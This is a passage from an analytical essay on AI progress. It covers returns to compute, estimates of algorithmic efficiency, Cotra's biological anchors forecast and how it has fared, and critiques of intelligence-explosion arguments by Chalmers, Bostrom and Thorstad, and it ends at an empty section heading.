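In each field, every tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount to performance. Performance therefore rose linearly only because compute grew exponentially. US government weather forecasters, for example, had nearly a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956. The average error in their three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. If computing power stopped getting cheaper, each further improvement of the same size would cost ten times as much as the last.

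Some of these figures are much better supported than others. The protein result is based on five systems. The oil result comes from one company because the data for the other three were too sparse or unreliable. It describes success after adjusting for a downward trend as the easier sites ran out. The chess result uses 31 programs and agrees with an estimate of 200 points that Deep Blue's engineers made while planning the machine.

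Thorstad adds an argument from Moore's law. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would believe. Anyone who does needs to explain what kind of intelligence has grown that much, and why its growth would bring a matching increase in the ability to design AI. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

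### Linear on which scale?

A chess rating depends on the scale chosen to express ability. The Elo system uses a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of d points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead gives 100 to 1, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by the same factor.

Thompson and colleagues' result implies that ten times the compute, by adding 242 Elo points, multiplies a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about four. The compute used by chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold between 1957 and 2019, which is eight tenfold steps. By this rule, that growth multiplied the odds by about 70,000. The same record shows linear growth when measured in Elo points and exponential growth when measured in odds.

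*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that ten times the training compute multiplies a language model's odds of answering an exam question correctly by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the log odds). A model that scored 50% would then score 69%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%. The same improvement in the odds would therefore add 19 percentage points to the first score and 5 to the second.

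This weakens the word "linear" in the objection more than the objection itself. Even measured in odds, performance grows less than proportionally with compute, as about the 0.6th power in chess and the 0.34th in the exam. Some of that is due to the tasks. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead instead of four means examining a million positions instead of ten thousand. Any program that searches this way will need exponentially more compute to look steadily further ahead, however its performance is measured.

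The 33-million-fold comparison also requires a scale on which one thing can be a certain number of times as intelligent as another, which the familiar scales don't provide. An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Without a scale that has a meaningful zero, the claims that intelligence has grown 33-million-fold and that it has grown more slowly than transistor counts are both undefined.

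Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to supply a measure that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. But Epoch AI suggests using the logarithm of that length as a measure of ability, which would turn steady exponential growth into linear growth. The right choice depends on what the measure is for. The hardware argument requires only that AI reach human level, which slow returns would delay but not rule out. Slow returns are more of a problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which requires each gain in ability to be large enough to help produce the next.

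### How much of the progress is due to compute

Researchers compare the gains from hardware and from better methods using effective compute, which is the compute the usual method would need to get the same result. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP and a method that needs a third of the usual compute, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compares hundreds of models and estimates that methods became about three times as efficient each year, or 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Physical compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 60% of the combined gain and better methods for 40%.

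Mertens and colleagues attribute more of the best models' performance to compute. They studied the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad knowledge exam. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best late model used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best early one, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered more for smaller models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of fifty. The study calculates compute from a model's size and its training text, so it provides little evidence about gains from reinforcement learning.

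The division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks with and without the improvements of the past decade. Most improvements saved less than half the compute at every scale they tried. But switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which process many tokens in parallel, gave an advantage that grew with the size of the training run.

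With all the changes they tested, including that switch, a very small model needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. They estimate that at the scale of 2023's models, the switch alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the 2022 correction to model sizes cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together these changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation, since their largest training run was several orders of magnitude below that scale. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a series of new ideas came from using one old idea with more compute, and it makes little sense to credit either the idea or the compute alone.

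The measured rate of progress depends on the models used for comparison. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large modern models improves in efficiency by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient, so it shows no improvement over time.

Better data may matter more than either additional computing power or better training methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's published training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by current standards, and careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han think work on methods was valuable mainly because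 it made very large training runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit that a measure of efficiency mostly leaves out.

In his 2026 essay, Ho guesses that better software, including data, now multiplies effective compute by about ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and fifty. He also finds this guess hard to reconcile with the similarity between older and newer models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the later one should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Because the contribution of software is so uncertain, the share of AI progress that comes from more computing power is almost as uncertain.

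### What AI systems can do and where they fall short

Many machine-learning systems have gone from about a tenth of human performance on a task to better than human within a few years. Müller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes this to better algorithms, cheaper computing and storage, and more investment, which together let developers train very large models on nearly all the data available.

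Board games allow a direct comparison between AI systems and the best human players. According to Thompson and colleagues, the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3547 by 2021, 665 points above the highest any person has reached. A lead of that size means odds of about 46 to one in Stockfish's favor. In Go, the program AlphaGo Zero had a rating more than 1,300 points above the human champion's.

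Language models can do a far wider range of tasks than a chess program, but test scores can overstate their ability, because developers can tune a model to do well on a particular test without making it equally good at real work. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks this is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. Training also works better on tasks with known answers, which give a model a clear reward to train on. The quality of a legal argument or a research plan is much harder to turn into a reward. Müller regards it as an open question whether AI is on course towards general intelligence.

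AI systems also still learn from far more data than people do. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 150 million words. Chinchilla was trained on roughly ten thousand times as many tokens in 2022, and later models have used many more. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made much progress in recent years on getting models to learn from less data, and thinks they have mainly broadened and improved the data.

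Nobody could have trained current language models on 2010 hardware, and the scaling laws give good reason to think that more compute is a large part of why these models are so capable. But recent gains do not follow compute closely. Ho observes that AI became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who helped start the deep learning boom, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow.

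A scaling law also cannot show how much compute human-level AI would take, which is the figure the hardware argument most depends on. It relates compute to error, and no level of error is known to correspond to human ability. Forecasters who want a date have to estimate that figure another way, and the best-known attempt again based its estimate on the brain.

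## A forecast built on brain comparisons and how it has fared

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the most careful version of the hardware argument. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's review, estimated when developers could afford to train *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, describes this in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Cotra had in mind something like a rise in world economic growth from 3% to 30% a year. Cheap human-level AI might well have that effect, so people usually read the forecast as one about human-level AI.

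Earlier forecasters estimated when a machine would be as fast as a brain, then allowed a couple of decades for the software. Cotra assumed that training would produce the software, so she asked how much compute the training would take and when somebody could afford it.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She guessed that an artificial system would be about ten times less efficient, so it would need 10¹⁶. The training compute then follows from a formula:

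training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^0.8)

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, here 10¹⁶. P is its number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of training examples it needs, which Cotra extrapolated from existing networks. K is about 1,700. H is the *horizon length*, the number of seconds of experience in each example.

Cotra based her estimate of P partly on existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input. A system working at human speed might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, given that people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. From this she put P at a thirtieth of F, or 3 × 10¹⁴, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

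Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one learning to run a company might not get it for years. The skill that matters most may be the human ability to learn new skills over months, which evolution selected for over whole lifetimes. But there are ways to shorten the wait. Human raters can reward behaviour that they expect to lead to good results later, as parents do when they reward children for doing homework, and a long chain of reasoning can be built from short steps. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about twenty.

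With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the central values give 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra instead drew each input from a range of values, and her median for horizons of this order was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

### Six anchors

That calculation is one of six "biological anchors", each a different guess about which biological fact best predicts how much computation training would take. The medians below assume the methods available in 2020.

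| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the compute a brain uses by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
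| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP, then multiplies that by 1,000 because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because she thought some company would probably have trained transformative AI already if so little compute were enough. For the same reason, she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to values up to 10²⁷, which raised the anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

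She estimated the total computation performed over evolution by assuming that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could do better than natural selection, which used enormous populations and a very noisy test of fitness, but she left the total unchanged, calling this "an easy fudge" to make up for things the estimate omitted.

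The weights are Cotra's personal judgments. The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* points to the usual Bayesian rule for combining two normally distributed estimates of one quantity, which averages them and gives more weight to the more precise one. Cotra's mixture instead assumes that one of the anchors is right, so it keeps the full spread between them. The mixture seems the better choice here, since nobody thinks the evolution anchor and the genome anchor are two measurements of the same thing.

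### From a training run to a date

Cotra then projected how much effective compute the largest training run would use each year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the main inputs. Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years.

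The sum for 2050 is easy to reconstruct from the table's assumptions that better algorithms halve the requirement every three years and that the American economy grows by 3% a year.

| | 2020 | 2050 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 million | $500 billion | 500,000× |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4,000× |
| Gain from algorithms | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000× |
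| Effective compute (FLOP) | 10²³ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10¹² × |

Cotra's middle estimate of the compute required is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs of 2020 used, and her model projects that effective compute will reach that level around 2050. Her full model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be available by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

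The algorithmic input had the weakest support. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research" on it and relied mainly on one 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, arguing that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't tune a method on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

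### Do biological comparisons carry any information?

Yudkowsky attacked biological forecasting in a 2021 essay that called it "the trick that never works". Scott Alexander retells the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that brains and trained networks work so differently that the compute one uses is no guide to what the other needs. People have been making such forecasts for decades, and he expected that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another one putting human-level AI thirty years away. In his view, the date depends on when researchers find the right methods. A new method can make possible what no amount of compute would have achieved with the old ones, much as many people could build an aeroplane by 1920 though nobody could in 1900.

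Cotra did have some evidence for using nature as a benchmark. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If the gap is similar for minds, the brain is a rough guide to what engineers will need. But Christiano compared physical artefacts, so applying his findings to learning algorithms is a large extrapolation.

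In December 2025, Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts like Cotra's guide its funding. One respondent defended her method as the worst way to predict AI "except all those other approaches that have been tried", but admitted that the evidence for a constant gap was an eight-page document. The respondent wanted someone to check whether the gap looked the same for the technology of 1950 or 2000, and nobody in the exchange did.

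Karnofsky gave Yudkowsky a different answer in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains how he thinks the method is useful. If 10⁴¹ FLOP would probably be enough to develop transformative AI even with the methods of 2020, and if developers will one day be able to afford it, then anyone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away needs to explain why, since better methods could only bring the date forward.

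Read as an upper bound, the forecast mostly withstands Yudkowsky's objection, because a new method that arrives early doesn't violate the bound. The forecast is much less useful as a lower bound. Cotra's 8% for 2030 implies that early arrival is unlikely, but her model can't rule out a method that needs far less compute than a brain comparison suggests.

### How much of the forecast is Moore's law?

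The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, that this was only one of many background assumptions and that working out a date from it was still useful.

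The figures support Alexander's case for the years before 2050. Cheaper compute accounts for 3.6 of the 12.3 orders of magnitude in the table, or about 29%. Spending accounts for nearly half, and algorithms for the rest. Nostalgebraist's case is stronger after 2050, because spending has reached its cap and can grow only with the economy. At 3% a year, it grows about fourfold in fifty years. Compute per dollar grows about 2,500-fold before reaching Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar in the late 2070s. The rise from 46% in 2050 to 78% in 2100 therefore depends far more on cheaper compute than on higher spending.

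nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image classifiers. This turned out to matter far more than Moore's law.

### The inputs after six years

Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was about right. A billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. This was partly luck. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, which would raise the forecast, but she also became less confident that anyone would spend a billion dollars on one run, which would lower it.

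Cotra's forecasts were more accurate overall than those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Hadshar compares the two using a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters answered similar questions. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure that developers had already passed when Hadshar wrote in 2023. They also thought spending would double only every 8.4 years. Using their numbers in Cotra's model moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090. They were more accurate than Cotra only on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, and that forecast was for image classification.

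For language models, the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated means a halving every seven or eight months. Keeping Cotra's other inputs as they are and changing only this one gives the following dates:

| Algorithms halve the compute needed every | Effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 years (within Cotra's range) | about 2050 |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted) | about 2040 |
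| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | about 2033 |

Cotra's forecast would have been ten years closer to current ones if she had not adjusted the image data. Alexander explains the rest of the gap by arguing that AlexNet's level of accuracy was an easy target by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made, while there was still a lot of room to improve at the frontier.

John Crox made the most thorough comparison in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Crox checked a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. In Davidson's model, effective compute initially grew about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data implied about twelvefold. Alexander uses slightly different figures of 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute and threefold in algorithms, which multiply to about 10.7-fold a year.

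Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth in total. This looks like a slip, since 3.6 is also the measured figure for physical compute alone, and Cotra's own inputs come to about 2.5-fold. It makes a difference of eight years:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's inputs) | 30 years | 2050 |
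| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for what she expected) | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 12 years | 2032 |

Alexander also reports that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch AI's numbers, puts human-level AI in 2030. Crox reached that date only by also lowering the model's compute requirement. The faster measured growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, about half of the correction. The rest came from a new guess about how much compute is enough, which cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the work of AI research and extrapolated from there, using Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox calls this change "more debatable" than the update to growth rates and admits that the starting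 percentage is hard to ground in data.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought the original model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities like the halving times. That seems right. With a range for algorithmic progress wide enough to include threefold a year, the model would have put much more than 8% probability before 2030, and readers could have seen which input deserved more research.

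### What the record can test

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one bad parameter spoiled the result. Critics replied in 2026 that the method was unsound whatever date it produced. Rough estimates work when every input is roughly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. Averaging six anchors doesn't help if none of them has anything to do with how AI works. These critics took the nematodes as a sign that the process behind the guesses was no longer grounded in reality. They were not reassured that the silliest anchors, one very high and one very low, happened to cancel out.

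Alexander thinks progress since 2020 has been smooth and driven by compute, as Cotra assumed, with no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The critics answer that reasoning models are such a paradigm and explain much of the recent speed-up. Alexander does accept Yudkowsky's argument that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's either way.

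Neither side can settle the matter yet, because Cotra's date depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much of it human-level AI requires, and the record so far bears mainly on the first. Effective compute has grown much faster than she expected. Nobody will know whether 10³⁵ FLOP is the right target until human-level AI exists and someone can work out what it took. Alexander finds that the anchors fit "how far it subjectively feels like it still has to go", which is a candid impression rather than a measurement.

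The lower anchors can be partly tested, because developers may pass those amounts of compute without producing transformative AI. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use about 10³⁰ effective FLOP. That is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median and a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. In 2020, Cotra gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. By the same reasoning, some of the weight on the lifetime anchor should now move to the higher anchors, which makes the forecast date a little later.

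Even this test is imprecise, because effective compute depends on the same contested estimate of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho guesses that software gains are tenfold a year. If that had held since 2020, effective compute would now be above 10³³ FLOP, well past the short-horizon median and close to the genome median.

If growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, the choice of anchor matters much less than it did in 2020. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by one year, compared with two and a half years at Cotra's growth rate. But growth in spending has to slow within a few years, for the reasons given earlier. If 10³⁵ FLOP turns out to be a thousand times too low, developers may have to cover the last three orders of magnitude at a pace much closer to the one Cotra assumed.

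## The step from human-level AI to superintelligence

Cotra's forecast ends at roughly human-level AI. Under the singularity hypothesis, far greater intelligence will follow soon afterwards. Good's reason was that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

In a reply to his commentators, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher offered at one of his talks. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects such an explosion. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits how well any of them can teach. Good's inference has the same form, so it works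 only if designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers divides Good's inference into two premises. One, the extension premise, is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person. It depends on what he calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of the brain. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible.

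The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, asks why anyone should expect the improvement to come soon. Deep learning had advanced largely through bigger networks and more data, while every improvement in the learning algorithms had taken people hard work. Getting better at recognising speech does not make a system better at designing learning algorithms. Walsh sees the same difference in people, who find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn. This is a serious objection to Good's inference but a weaker one to the extension premise, because a bigger network is an extension of the method. But relying on bigger networks makes the premise depend on a supply of more compute.

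The amplification premise covers the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Let AI₀ be the human designers, AI₁ the first system more intelligent than they are, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to theirs. Chalmers claims that each AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ at least δ times as intelligent as itself. If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

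The claim that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence rests on the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people design a system, AI₁, that is 10% more intelligent than they are, and its capacity for design is also 10% greater, it can design a system 10% more intelligent than itself. Without the thesis, the gains might shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, in which case no system in the series would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

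The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the possibility that the steps could shrink. Chalmers answered that the argument's definitions rule this out, because every step has to be at least δ. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether a successor at least δ more intelligent will always be possible. Chalmers agrees that this depends largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

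The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI over enough generations. The quantity that grows need not be intelligence. Chalmers suggests programming ability, provided that AIs that are better at programming can write AIs that are better still, and that other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improve along with it.

Chalmers offers only brief evidence for the thesis. He writes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from one moment in the early history of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the same relation holds through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and design ability,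 since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't help much, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers makes a better case that intelligence can exceed the human level, arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit. But that argument doesn't show how large each step would be or how long it would take.

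### Where the speed explosion gets its doublings

In the speed explosion, AIs design the processors they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the time elapsed after n doublings is

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 × (1 − ½ⁿ) years

The series never passes four years, however many doublings it contains.

This is Moore's law, except that the two years are years of work as the designers experience them. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, because progress would speed up enormously instead of slowing down as people usually expect. The series depends on three assumptions.

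The four-year total assumes that each doubling takes roughly the same amount of work. For chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. This increase alone would not prevent the explosion. If every doubling takes q times as much work as the last, the whole series takes 4/(2 − q) years, which is finite as long as q is less than 2. With q at 1.14, the total rises from four years to about 4.7.

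For speed to become infinite by some date, thinking also has to be the only thing that takes time. Suppose each new generation of processors needs six months of factory construction that nobody can shorten. Ten doublings then take nine years, and the interval between doublings never falls below six months. Speed still grows exponentially and fast, but it never becomes infinite.

Finally, the argument requires endless doublings. Chalmers accepts that this is physically impossible and claims only that speed might approach the physical limit, which he thinks is far beyond the speed of the human brain. Since clock speeds levelled off, chip designers have also relied on adding parallel processors, which helps to run more AIs but does not always make one AI think faster. This argument depends more directly on extrapolating hardware growth than any other argument for a rapid takeoff.

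### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a more general model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

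Suppose an AI does all the work on its own improvement, so that O equals I. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. In the table, each system starts with an intelligence of 1, which would double in a year at the initial rate of improvement.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence after t years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | just under 1 year |
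| Constant (R = 1) | dI/dt = I | eᵗ | 6.9 years |
| Rises slowly (R = √I) | dI/dt = √I | (1 + t/2)² | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 999 years |

Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, which may be too slow to count as an explosion. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Growth is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves.

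Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance takes Moore's law as its guide. He supposes that a roughly constant outside effort, c, doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law plus advances in software. Constant effort that yields exponential growth means that dI/dt = cI, so R must be 1/I. Once the AI contributes as much as its human developers, the total effort is c + I, and

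dI/dt = (c + I) × I

With t in months from that point, the solution is I/(c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18). After 7.5 months the right-hand side is two thirds, so I has doubled from c to 2c. At 18 months the right-hand side reaches 1, which no finite I can satisfy. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, but I becomes infinite in it because it assumes that intelligence has grown like computer hardware capacity.

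Thorstad objects that researchers did not hold their effort constant and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. The point about effort weakens the argument less than he suggests, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per *unit* of improvement, while the chip study measured the effort per *doubling*. Transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over the period, so the effort needed to add one transistor to a chip fell by a factor of more than 100,000, even though each doubling became harder. If AI researchers' output grew in proportion to transistor counts, the equation's solution would still go to infinity.

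The point about intelligence matters much more. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of ability, as the chess ratings suggest, the effort per unit of ability rose eighteen-fold, and growth would be slower than exponential. The answer therefore depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, which is a reason to ask about research output instead. Based on the history of chips, hardware doublings would come faster and faster if each one made AI researchers more than about 14% more productive. But the eighteen-fold increase was in labour and capital together, and AI researchers would supply only the labour.

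Bostrom also expects some quick gains once an AI reaches human level. It could read a whole library in weeks, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, one participant doubted that these gains would still be available, because developers would surely have already used cheap hardware and the contents of the internet to reach human level. The participant was right about reading, since developers now train language models on nearly all the text they can get. But hardware could still provide a quick gain, because the computers that train a large model can afterwards run tens of thousands of copies of it.

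### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad begins his wider case by arguing that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence has a low prior probability, so those who predict it need strong evidence and not just a possible mechanism.

Economic history makes the claim a little less extraordinary. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump would shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. However, two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and Hutter warns that people can choose the data for such series to fit the pattern.

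The next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so better researchers cannot remove it. That is true, but they can work fast enough to make up for it. The chip industry kept density doubling by adding researchers and money, and AI researchers might be much easier to add than human ones. This doesn't always work, because a fall in productivity as large as the one in drug research, more than forty-fold, is hard to make up for.

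Bottlenecks are the hardest of these problems to get around. If nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A hundredfold speedup of the nine tenths already makes the whole 9.2 times as fast, so speeding it up further adds little. Thorstad lists slow processes that better hardware depends on, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. He doesn't show that these make up as much as a tenth of the work, and people can also work on speeding them up. But an intelligence explosion can continue over many orders of magnitude only if the slow share of the work becomes almost nothing.

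Thorstad also points to physical limits, observing that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that packing more of them together creates heat that chips cannot easily shed. Hutter had pointed out in 2012 that computers were so far from the ultimate physical limits that reaching them would transform the world, even without a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Both can be right, because distant limits leave room for a great deal of growth but do not guarantee that it will be fast.

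### What exactly would explode?

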